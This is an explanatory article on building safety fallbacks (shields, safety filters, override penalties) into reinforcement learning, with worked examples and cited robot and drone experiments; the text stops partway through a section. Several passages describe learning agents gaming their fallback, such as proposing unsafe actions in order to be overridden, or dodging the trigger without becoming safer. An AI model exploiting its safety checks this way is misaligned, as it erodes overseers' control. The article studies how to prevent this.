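# Building Safety Fallbacks into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms

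## What is a safety fallback, and what would building it in mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. On real machines, some errors are too damaging to learn from, so engineers often add a safety fallback, a mechanism that takes over when the program's next action looks dangerous. It might brake, switch to a simple controller that the engineers trust, or ask a human. The fallback is usually a wrapper, meaning that it changes what the machine does without changing the learning rule. Building it in would mean making it part of the learning. For example, the program could learn from the moments when the fallback steps in, or use the fallback's estimate of danger to help choose which actions to try next. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

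### Learning from reward

For example, a small wheeled robot might fetch parcels on a raised platform with an open ledge. Once a second, its control program, the agent, receives the *state*, which is the robot's distance from the ledge and the locations of the parcels. The agent picks an *action*, here a distance to drive in the next second, from −1 (1 metre away from the ledge) to +1 (1 metre towards it). It then receives a new state and a number, the *reward*, perhaps 1 for each parcel fetched and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and learning means adjusting the policy to collect more reward.

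More reward over the long run, that is. The usual measure is the *discounted return*,

g = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a delay of ten seconds cuts a parcel's worth to about a third.

The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts from arbitrary guesses of Q for the best possible policy and corrects one of them after every step:

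Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there, and the step size α sets how far the guess moves. Suppose the old guess was 2, the reward is 1, and the best guess in the new state is 3. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bracket equals 1.7 and the guess rises to 2.17.

Finding that maximum is easy with five possible moves and hard with a continuous range. *Policy gradient* methods therefore adjust the policy directly: they nudge its parameters θ in whatever direction raises the expected return J. Many of them also train a *critic*, a learned estimate of how good states or actions are. For a policy π that outputs one definite action, the gradient is

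∇θ J = E [ ∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q(s, a) ],

the average of two factors multiplied together: how the action shifts when the parameters shift, and how the critic's estimate shifts when the action does.

Both approaches need *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best, typically by acting at random now and then or by adding noise. Near a ledge, such an action could make the agent fall. On-policy algorithms need records of what the current policy did, while off-policy algorithms like Q-learning can also learn from actions chosen by something else, such as a fallback.

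### The trigger and the safer behaviour

A safety fallback consists of a *trigger*, which tests whether an action or a state is too risky, and a *fallback policy*, the safer behaviour that takes over when it is. The *proposed action* is the one the agent's policy selects, and the *executed action* is the one the machine carries out. An *override* is a step at which the fallback makes the two differ. A *safety filter* is a fallback that checks every proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones.

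Some aircraft already have fallbacks of this kind. In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the F-16 lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system decides when to act. It computes where the recovery manoeuvre would take the aircraft and takes over when that path meets the terrain. Here it took over from a human pilot, but the scheme is the same when the controller is software.

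A trigger has to look ahead because failure can become unavoidable well before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot brake in time. To stop within that distance, a car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second would have to be going about 7 miles per hour or less. The trigger should protect the *safe action set*, the actions in a given state after which the machine can still avoid failure forever. But a trigger that activates too readily is also a problem. One F-16 pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

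The fallback policy doesn't have to bring the system to a stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it circles; a spacecraft can drift into a safe orbit. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies the same scheme to AI systems that interact with people, argues that any fallback policy will do, provided that the trigger accurately predicts whether that policy will keep the system safe. A less capable fallback can recover from fewer states, so the agent must stay within a smaller set of states.

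### Three ways of changing an action

Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from the ledge and the trigger keeps a margin of 0.1 metres, so any drive up to +0.5 is safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods for handling unsafe actions into masking, replacement and projection.

*Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If the robot has five moves (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1) and its policy gives them probabilities of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 per cent, the mask removes +1 and scales the other probabilities up to roughly 17, 17, 33 and 33 per cent. *Replacement* swaps the agent's proposed action, such as +0.9, for one that may be unrelated to it, either a fixed action such as stopping or a random safe one. *Projection* swaps the proposal for the nearest safe action, here +0.5.

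These methods differ in what they require of the engineer. Replacement needs only a check on the proposed action and a known safe alternative. Projection has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Masking needs the set of safe actions worked out in advance, which is awkward when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues map the full range of actions onto a smaller safe range with the same centre. In our ledge example, that would limit actions to between −0.5 and +0.5, so the robot could no longer back away at full speed.

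These methods also change which actions the agent tries. Projection turns every proposal between +0.5 and +1 into exactly +0.5, so the robot spends an outsized share of its training right at the limit. A fixed replacement gives it a lot of practice at standing still. In tests on balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that all three methods kept the agent safe and that replacement, the simplest, did best on average over five learning algorithms. Both tasks reward staying near a balanced state, where safety and success mostly coincide. The ranking may not hold for a robot whose parcels lie at the edge.

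### From Simplex to shielding

The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Control engineers know it as the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha summed up as using simplicity to control complexity. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They can guarantee correct output whatever the fast program does by letting it rearrange the list but not alter its items, checking that the result is in order, and running the slow program if the check fails or time runs out.

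A steering command cannot be checked this way, because often nobody can tell whether it is correct. Simplex therefore accepts a command only if the state that follows is still within the stability margin. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose complex flight software is supposed to stay within the range that a second controller, based on the old and well-understood control laws of the 747, can handle. Engineers can change the complex part without repeating the safety proof, because the guarantee does not depend on how that part works. This is a considerable advantage for a controller that changes every time it learns.

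*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to learning agents. Its *shield* is a safety filter that an algorithm derives in advance from a safety rule, written in a formal logic of time, and a coarse model of how the environment can respond. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent in a game and finds the states from which the agent can obey the rule whatever the environment does. One example is a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve, once open, has to stay open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres a second. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A shield can either remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. The second kind works even on an agent that has finished training.

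Classical shields forbid any action that could lead to disaster, however unlikely, which in an uncertain world may rule out nearly everything. A shield could instead tolerate a small risk, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no such shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every acceptable policy. In their counterexample, a coin toss sends the agent down one of two paths, each with a fatal option, and the rule allows a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A policy that takes the fatal option on only one path is acceptable, but one that takes it on both is not. A shield can observe only the path the agent is on, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow an unacceptable one.

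### Five depths

A fallback can be built into a learning system at five depths, which differ in how much information about the fallback reaches the learner. A designer can combine fallbacks at several depths.

At depth 1, the fallback is used only in deployment. The agent trains without it, perhaps in a simulator, and engineers add it afterwards. Because the agent has not learned to account for the fallback, the likely result is *chattering*, in which the policy repeatedly outputs actions that the filter blocks and the machine jerks back and forth. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the drop in performance on a simulated drone. An agent trained without a filter scored 222 out of a possible 250 when it flew without one, and 200 when it flew with one.

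At depth 2 the fallback is also active during training, as part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this environment a filtered MDP (a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an environment). When the agent chooses action a in state s, the next state and the reward depend on φ(s, a), the action that the filter lets through, instead of a. If our robot's filter projects, choosing "drive +0.9" at the ledge moves the robot half a metre. The learning algorithm needs no change, but it isn't told when the filter overrides an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) points out that the critic has to work out the filter's effect from the data alone. The data can be enough to change the agent's behaviour. In *Turning Safety into Competence*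 (2026), robot policies that train with the filter they will have at deployment learn to do the task in ways that avoid needless overrides.

Depth 3 changes the data and rewards. After each step the algorithm stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the new state. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record a step in which the fallback overrides the proposed action. The algorithm can store the proposed +0.9 with the unchanged reward, which is the same as depth 2. It can store +0.9 with an *override penalty*, an amount subtracted from the reward because the fallback stepped in. It can store the executed +0.5, or it can store two records, one with the penalised proposal and one with the executed action. The penalised record shows that the proposal was unacceptable, the record of the executed action shows which action produced the outcome, and storing both gives the learner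 both pieces of information.

At depth 4 the fallback becomes the last stage of the policy, and gradients pass through it. In the policy gradient above, the action that counts is now the executed one, so the first factor gains a term for how the executed action moves when the proposed action moves. That sensitivity is what the learner has at this depth and lacks at the others. Some fallbacks have none to give: if the robot always stops when the trigger fires, then proposing +0.8 instead of +0.9 changes nothing and the gradient is zero. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the abrupt switch with a blend,

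executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action,

in which λ rises from 0 to 1 with the danger of the state. With λ = 0.5 and stopping as the safe action, a proposal of +0.9 becomes +0.45, and a change in the proposal comes through at half strength. Sha, whose Simplex architecture kept the trusted and untrusted parts strictly apart, is one of the co-authors.

At depth 5, the fallback changes the learning rule itself, meaning the value estimates, the update or the way of exploring. Krasowski and colleagues describe this for Q-learning with a mask. When the agent explores, it draws only from the safe actions, and the maximum in the update runs only over the safe actions in the next state. If the mask restricted only the choice of actions, the robot would never try +1 at the ledge, the estimate for +1 would stay at its initial guess, and the update could carry that guess back to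 every state that leads to the ledge. Masking the update requires knowing which actions are safe even when the agent hasn't proposed them, so the algorithm must store or recompute this information for every next state it learns from. The blend that Cao and colleagues use also changes the learning rule, because it multiplies the variance of the exploration noise by (1 − λ)², which reduces it to a quarter at λ = 0.5.

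### What integration should bring

People who build a fallback into learning hope for fewer failures during training, better performance afterward, and an agent that stays safe if the fallback is missing or wrong. The drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues is relevant to all three. A simulated quadrotor had five seconds to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. Some agents trained without the filter, with or without a penalty for breaking the limits. Others trained with the filter, a penalty for being overridden, and starting points from which the drone could always stay safe.

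| Training | Training steps that broke a limit | Final return with the filter | Final return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for breaking limits | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, override penalty weight 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, override penalty weight 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The filter greatly reduced failures during training, though the task made the gain look larger. The figure of eight was slightly larger than the permitted area, so an unfiltered agent that flew the course perfectly would still break the limits. The filter also made each training step about five times slower. Still, no penalty for breaking the limits reduced failures nearly as much. Oh and colleagues note that constrained optimisation, which caps the expected harm from failures, can still allow a rare catastrophe.

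The evidence on final performance is weaker. The best filtered agent beat the best unfiltered one by less than four points, with a standard deviation of about 14 in each group. On a real drone, the scores were 316 for training with the filter, 312 for training with a penalty for breaking limits, and 264 for training with neither. Most of the improvement seems to come from including any safety signal in training.

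The evidence is weakest for the hope that an agent can learn to do without its fallback. The agent that scored highest with the filter fell to 31 when the researchers removed it. A penalty ten times heavier kept the average at 210.7, but with a standard deviation of 50. Without the filter, every kind of agent in the experiment broke the limits. A faulty fallback could be worse than none. The designers of the F-16 system had to make sure that, if a navigation unit failed, the recovery manoeuvre would not roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An agent trained with a reliable fallback has little or no experience of the states it would have to recover from if the fallback failed.

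## How much can a fallback achieve from outside the algorithm?

In principle, an agent with a fallback outside the algorithm can become as good as the best agent that never fails. Oh and colleagues proved this for depth 2, where the fallback is part of the environment in both training and deployment and the learning algorithm is unchanged, provided the safety filter is good enough. Engineers could then build one filter and use it with any standard learning algorithm. However, the proof requires a filter that nobody can compute exactly for most machines, so much depends on how well agents perform with a worse one.

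### The best policy that never fails

Oh and colleagues call their problem a *safety-critical Markov decision process*. It is an ordinary environment plus a failure set F, the states that the agent must never enter. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return among those that satisfy

P(the agent never enters F) = 1.

Some states outside F are already hopeless, like that of the car two feet from the wall. The theory therefore uses Ω\*, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Suppose that our parcel robot fails if it comes within 0.1 metres of the ledge. It stops dead after each drive, so Ω\* is simply the rest of the platform. For a machine with momentum, Ω\* depends on speed as well as position. The safe action set is then

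A_safe(s) = { a : every possible next state lies in Ω\* }.

In every state s of Ω\*, a *perfect filter* φ replaces unsafe actions with safe ones and leaves safe actions unchanged. That is, φ(s, a) is always in A_safe(s), and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe. A filter is too lenient if it ever outputs an unsafe action, and too strict if it ever changes a safe one.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

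The theorem has three parts, which apply to an agent that trains and runs with the same perfect filter:

1. *Safe learning.* Whatever the agent proposes during training, it never leaves Ω\*.
2. *Convergence.* Any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
3. *Optimality.* If the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any never-failing policy can earn in the original environment.

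Learning is safe by the definition of the filter. It also converges, because the filtered environment is an ordinary environment with fixed rules, so the usual convergence proofs apply.

Optimality takes one more step. Let V(s) be the best return available from state s. Among safe policies in the original environment, it satisfies

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

In the filtered environment the agent may propose anything, but the filter decides what happens:

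V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from the ledge and its four safe moves (−1, −0.5, 0 and +0.5) are worth 2, 3, 4 and 6. The filter turns the unsafe +1 into a stop, so proposing +1 is worth 4. The best of the five proposals is worth 6, and so is the best of the four safe moves.

In every state, the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the agent can still choose them, and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one, so the agent gains nothing by proposing it. The two equations therefore have the same maximum. Because γ is less than 1, each equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal too.

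This argument holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one. A filter that always stops the robot allows the same best return as one that picks the nearest safe drive, though the choice may affect how quickly the agent learns.

### What the proof takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is that a perfect filter is available. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard method for computing one does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues simulated a drone with twelve such variables.

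Some systems have no useful perfect filter, even in theory. If a gust of wind can have any strength, there is always a tiny chance that it will blow the robot off the ledge, so no state is certain to be safe and Ω\* is empty. Heck and colleagues showed with their coin-toss example that a filter that tolerates a small risk cannot be perfect either.

The filter must also stay the same throughout training, because changing it changes the environment the agent is learning about. This rules out filters that learn alongside the agent, though using one may do little harm in practice. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) kept updating a learned filter while an agent trained on a simulated driving task. That agent scored 19.2, compared with 18.5 for one that trained with the finished filter from the start.

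Training must start inside Ω\*. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ensured this by drawing random starting states and discarding any from which the filter could not find a safe plan. Outside a simulator, a machine can end up in danger through no action of its own. Zhang and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot that someone pushes near an area it must not enter, such as the space where a person is standing. When no action looks safe, their filter favours the one with the least predicted harm, and the robot learned to fall away from the person. It stayed out of the area in 85 per cent of trials, compared with 22 per cent without a filter. A simpler filter, which adjusted only the robot's walking speed and direction, kept it out in 84.5 per cent.

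The agent must have the same filter at deployment, because the theorem doesn't cover the policy on its own. With a projecting filter, the robot gets the same result whether it proposes +0.5 or +0.9, so it has no incentive to learn the difference. This helps explain why the drones with light override penalties did so badly when the researchers removed the filter.

The theorem describes the limit of training and gives no estimate of how long it takes to get there. It also requires the conditions of the original convergence proofs, such as trying every action often enough. Such proofs exist for Q-learning with a table of values, but generally not for the large neural networks that researchers use in practice.

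A filter can speed up learning by keeping the agent out of useless states. The drones trained with a filter and safe starting states reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than those trained without either. But their steps were so much slower that they would have needed about twice the computing time. In a more detailed simulator, where the simulation took longer, the filter added only about 14 per cent to the time per step.

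### Robot cars in a walled square

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Their agent was a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed spot without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle and again had to avoid crossing the wall.

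The car's sensors gave 40 readings in one task and 72 in the other, far too many for an exact filter. The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy and an estimate of danger in advance, and built two filters from them. The *value-based* filter overrides the agent when the estimated danger is too high. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can reach a known safe state, in this case a standstill. Errors in the danger estimate can therefore make the rollout-based filter too strict but not unsafe.

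The two baselines were constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the expected number of violations within a set limit, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. In the SAC baseline, each episode ended at the first violation, so that an agent that crashed lost its future rewards. The filtered agents also used SAC. Each method had five training runs, of 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

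With the rollout-based filter, the cars had no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. In Goal, both filtered agents matched the return of ordinary SAC, while CPO did so only after much longer training. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with the highest return, probably because driving fast near a wall causes many crashes and the filter prevented them during training.

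These results fit the theorem, but they do not show that the agents reached the best safe return, which nobody knows for these tasks. The comparison also leaves out the work of building the filter. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the agents had for Goal, and the violation counts cover only the later task training. One filter can serve many tasks in the same environment, so this work would not have to be repeated for each task. The rollout-based filter also made its predictions with the same simulator the car was driving in, which gave it a perfect model of the world that a real car would not have.

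### Filters that are too strict or too lenient

Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler test in which the best safe return is known. A point moves along a line and can change its speed by at most 1 unit per second every second. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away. The best safe policy is therefore to rush to the boundary and brake just in time to stop there. A point at position p with outward speed v can stop in time if p + v²/2 ≤ 1, so halfway to the boundary it may travel at up to 1 unit per second.

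| Controller | Return | Safe episodes, from starts where safety was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution, no learning | −219.4 | 100% |
| Agent with a filter based on the true physics | −219.4 | 100% |
| Agent with a learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Agent with a simplified filter, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Agent with a simplified filter, lenient setting | −187.5 | 0% |

With a filter based on the true physics, the agent matched the exact solution almost perfectly, as the theorem predicts. The simplified filter ignored the limit on braking. Its cautious setting reduced the agent's return by 22 points and still allowed a few violations, so the filter was too strict in some states and too lenient in others. The lenient setting gave the highest return, but only because the agent broke the rule every time. A perfect filter lets the agent earn as much as the best safe policy,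 which may be much less than an unsafe policy earns.

The proof of optimality also shows what the agent loses when a filter is safe but too strict. If the filter accepts only some of the safe actions and replaces every other action with one of those, the agent can still learn the best policy that uses only the accepted actions, but it loses whatever the rejected actions would have added. For example, if a parcel lies within the robot's 10-centimetre margin, the robot will never learn to fetch it, however long it trains. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend the most permissive filter available, which is good advice as long as the filter is still safe.

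There is no similar result for filters that are sometimes too lenient. Zhang and colleagues say their learned filter has no formal guarantee of safety or optimality.

### Repeated overrides

At depth 1, even a perfect filter can lead to poor performance. Suppose our robot learned in a simulator without a ledge, and its policy at a certain spot is always to drive +1. The filter stops it each time, so the robot stays safe but never leaves that spot.

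In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to find the shortest path to a goal on a small grid, then put new obstacles in its way. Without a shield, the agent hit an obstacle. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves by stopping, it stayed in front of the obstacle indefinitely and never reached the goal. In a second grid, a closed gate blocked the path until the third step. The same shield gave the best possible result there because waiting happened to be the right move.

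In machines that move continuously, the usual symptom is chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how sharply a drone's motor commands changed from step to step when it flew with the filter. The score was 16.4 for drones trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for breaking limits, and 7.5 for the highest-return drones among those trained with the filter. Drones trained with only a penalty scored between 3.2 and 10.0, depending on the size of the penalty. Training with the filter is therefore not the only way to reduce chattering, since any policy that has learned to keep away from the limits will rarely trigger the filter.

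A designer can also leave the policy alone and make the filter look further ahead. The shield that Jin and colleagues propose checks whether the agent's plan will become unsafe within the next few steps. If so, it simulates what would happen with the shield active, updates a temporary copy of the agent's Q-values, and chooses an action from those. Looking one step ahead was enough to get the agent around the obstacles on a route about 6 per cent longer than the shortest. The method requires a model of the environment. Looking two steps ahead instead of one also raised computing time per move from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, even on a tiny grid.

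### Robot dogs and a touchdown line

The largest comparison between training with a filter and adding it afterwards comes from *Turning Safety into Competence*. In its touchdown game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If they collide, the one approaching faster is at fault.

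In the method's first stage, a robot learns to stay safe while a simulated adversary tries to make it fail. This produces a fallback policy and an estimate of danger, which together form the filter. In the second stage, the robots learn to win by playing against current and earlier versions of each other, with the filter active throughout. The reward has no term for the filter, and the robots keep the filter at deployment.

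The theorem also extends to two-player games, where an action counts as safe only if it keeps the player safe whatever the opponent does. Suppose both players have perfect filters and have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can do better by changing its policy alone. Then their filtered policies are also in equilibrium in the original game, as long as both players stick to safe policies. If a player had a better safe policy, that policy would have passed through the filter unchanged, so the player could already have used it in the filtered game. The guarantee does not cover a reckless opponent, who may gain an advantage by risking a crash.

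The researchers trained without a filter in four ways: ending the episode at a violation, subtracting a penalty, CPO, and a *Lagrangian* method, which adjusts the penalty automatically to meet a budget. They tested each with no filter and with the filter added at deployment, which gave the eight baselines. The table shows the results for a version of the game in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

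| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter at deployment | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Trained with the filter | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

Adding the filter at deployment made three of the four methods win less often. The best of them lost 22 points and became no safer. The researchers think these robots played weakly because their policies kept proposing unsafe actions, which the filter repeatedly overrode. In the symmetric version of the game, the added filter made all four methods safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. The robots trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of those games, compared with 56 per cent for the next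 best method.

The symmetric games also included reckless opponents, because half of the baselines had no filter. Against the robots trained with the filter, the strongest opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11 per cent of games. For the other methods, that margin was between 54 and 75 per cent. The filter's advantage therefore seems to extend beyond what the theorem covers. But the robots trained with it still broke a safety rule in 10 to 12 per cent of games.

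The researchers then had a real robot play against a person, ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. The robot trained with the filter succeeded seven times in each role. The best baseline, whose training episodes ended at a violation, succeeded five times as attacker and six as defender. These differences are small for ten trials. None of the baselines had a filter in these matches, so the hardware results cannot separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of having one during play.

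### A guarantee added after training

Sometimes a policy is already trained and can't be retrained. A wrapper can still offer a guarantee, though of a different kind. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) introduced CALF-Wrapper, which combines a trained policy with a fallback policy that reliably reaches a goal and stays there. For a pendulum, the goal might be to stand upright.

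A lack of progress, rather than danger, triggers the fallback. The wrapper uses the trained policy's own critic, which estimates the expected return from each state, and stores a record value. If the critic's estimate for the current state exceeds the record by at least a fixed amount ν, the trained policy acts and the wrapper updates the record. Otherwise the fallback policy usually acts, but the wrapper sometimes lets the trained policy act, with a probability that shrinks over time.

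The proof is short. If the critic's estimates start at v₀ and never exceed a maximum v̄, the record can rise at most (v̄ − v₀)/ν times. The probabilities of the random exceptions have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many occur. After some point, therefore, the fallback policy chooses every action. If it reaches the goal from every state with probability at least 1 − ε, so does the combination.

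This holds however bad the trained policy is, but it guarantees little over any particular length of time. In the pendulum experiments in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026), ν was about 0.0155 and the maximum estimate was 0. If the critic's estimate started at −100, the record could rise about 6,450 times, but an episode lasted only 200 steps.

The wrapper's performance depended heavily on how good the trained policy was. With a well-trained pendulum policy, one setting of the wrapper reached the goal in every trial, with an average return of −203. The trained policy alone reached the goal in 77 per cent of trials and averaged −341, and the fallback policy alone averaged −373. Across four tasks and six settings, the wrapper's return was significantly higher than the fallback policy's in 23 of 24 comparisons when the trained policy was good,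 but significantly lower in 15 of 24 when the trained policy was poor. For a simulated underwater vehicle with a poor policy, one setting reached the goal every time, but its return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback policy alone.

Episode length also matters. When the settings let a well-trained policy choose about 72 per cent of the actions, a treasure-collecting robot ended only 6 per cent of episodes at its goal. The guarantee still held, but the other episodes ended before the fallback policy could get the robot there.

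Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of safety limits. Their proof assumes that the fallback policy can reach the goal from any state, so it does not apply to a machine that can damage itself beyond recovery. For example, our parcel robot could drive off the ledge while the critic's estimates were still rising.

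## What should the learner be told when the fallback takes over?

When a fallback overrides an action, the algorithm can store the proposed action, the executed action or both, and it can subtract a penalty from the reward. Storing the proposed action with a penalty is the best-supported default. It did best on average in the main benchmark, and without a penalty an agent may come to rely on the fallback. But the right penalty size varies by task, and none of these records shows what the unsafe action would have done. The main experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and nearly all took place in simulation.

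### One choice, four records

Suppose our parcel robot makes a single choice between proposing a short cut along the ledge and proposing the long way round, which gives a reward of 6. The filter always replaces the short cut with a stop, which the robot cannot propose itself. At first, stopping gives a reward of 0. The learner keeps one estimate for each proposal and tries both many times. If there is an override penalty, it is 2.

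If the learner stores the proposed action with the unchanged reward, its estimate for the short cut settles at 0, so it prefers the long way. With the penalty, the estimate settles at −2, and the learner still prefers the long way.

Storing only the executed action is riskier. Every attempt at the short cut is then recorded as a stop, so the estimate for the short cut never changes from its initial value. An agent whose estimates start at 0 will end up preferring the long way. If the estimates start high to encourage exploration, as is common, say at 10, the agent will keep proposing the short cut and earning nothing, no matter how long it trains. A neural network would be harder to predict, because its estimate for the short cut would also change as it learned about similar actions.

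Storing both records avoids this problem, because the penalised proposal brings the estimate for the short cut down to −2.

Now suppose that a member of staff finishes the delivery whenever the robot stops, so stopping pays 7.

| Record after an override | Estimate for the short cut if stopping pays 0 | Preferred proposal | Estimate for the short cut if stopping pays 7 | Preferred proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
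| Proposed action, reward unchanged | 0 | Long way | 7 | Short cut |
| Proposed action, penalty of 2 | −2 | Long way | 5 | Long way |
| Executed action only | Initial value | Depends on initial value | Initial value | Depends on initial value |
| Both, penalty of 2 | −2 | Long way | 5 | Long way |

Without a penalty, the agent now proposes the short cut so that it will be stopped. In a sense it has learned correctly, because proposing the short cut does earn 7 while the filter is there, and this would be the best policy under the theorem by Oh and colleagues. The behavior is a problem if the reward leaves something out, such as staff time, or if the filter might one day be missing.

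With a penalty p for each override, the agent compares 7 − p with 6, so any penalty above 1 makes the long way better. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent would still propose the short cut. In general, the penalty has to exceed the difference between what the agent gets from an override and what it could get without one. Engineers seldom know this difference in advance, and it can vary from state to state.

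The result also depends on whether the robot can propose stopping. If it can, any penalty above 0 ends the overrides, because the robot gets the full 7 by proposing the stop itself. Records of executed actions are also more useful, since the learner can learn the value of stopping from every override. But the robot still leaves the delivery to the staff, because an override penalty discourages unsafe proposals without correcting a reward for stopping that is too high.

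### When the fallback is gone

Now remove the filter, and suppose that the short cut sends the robot off the ledge at a cost of 100. In the two-choice version, an agent that prefers the long way still earns 6. Three kinds of agent drive off the ledge:

- an agent that trained without a penalty while stopping paid 7
- an agent that trained with a penalty below 1 while stopping paid 7
- an agent that stored only executed actions and started with a high estimate for the short cut

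Even the agents that choose the long way have not learned how dangerous the short cut is. The penalised agents estimate its value at −2 or 5, when the true value is −100. If the long way were later blocked and became worth −5, an agent that valued the short cut at −2 would take it. If a filter replaces many unsafe proposed actions with the same stop, the learner also cannot tell which of them are worse, a problem known as action aliasing.

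### How heavy should the penalty be?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made the penalty grow with the size of the correction:

reward for learning = task reward − α × (proposed action − executed action)²

If our robot proposes +0.9 and the filter reduces it to +0.5, the penalty is 0.16α. In theory, any positive α should ensure that the best policy never triggers an override, because the agent could get the same result without the penalty by proposing the corrected action itself.

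In practice the penalty weight α matters, and one reason may be random exploration. Suppose the reward equals the distance driven towards the ledge, up to the limit of +0.5, and exploration adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. If the robot aims for +0.5, it drives 0.5 half the time and 0.4 the other half, an average of 0.45. If it aims for +0.6, the filter ensures it always drives exactly 0.5. Aiming too far therefore raises the average reward by 0.05 and the average penalty by 0.015α. When α is below about 3.3, the gain is larger than the added penalty, so the robot learns to use the filter to cancel its own exploration noise.

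In the simulated drone experiment, agents trained with a penalty weight of 1 did badly without the filter, and those trained with a weight of 0.1 did even worse, scoring 11. A weight of 10 fixed this only on average, since scores without the filter had a standard deviation of 50. At a weight of 100, that standard deviation fell to 19, and agents scored 202 with or without the filter. The heaviest penalty therefore made agents perform most reliably without the filter, but their return was about 12 points lower than at the best setting. Heavier penalties also led to fewer violations without the filter, but never to none.

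The agents for the real drone trained in a more detailed simulator, where the filter was less accurate and the trade-off was similar. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 cut the share of training steps that broke a limit from 11.9 to 2.7 per cent, while the return on the real drone fell from 314 to 306, out of a possible 375. A heavy penalty can also encourage an agent to find ways to avoid triggering the fallback that don't make it any safer.

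The researchers also tested every combination of filtering, the override penalty and safe starting states. With a weight of 1, each change helped in a different way:

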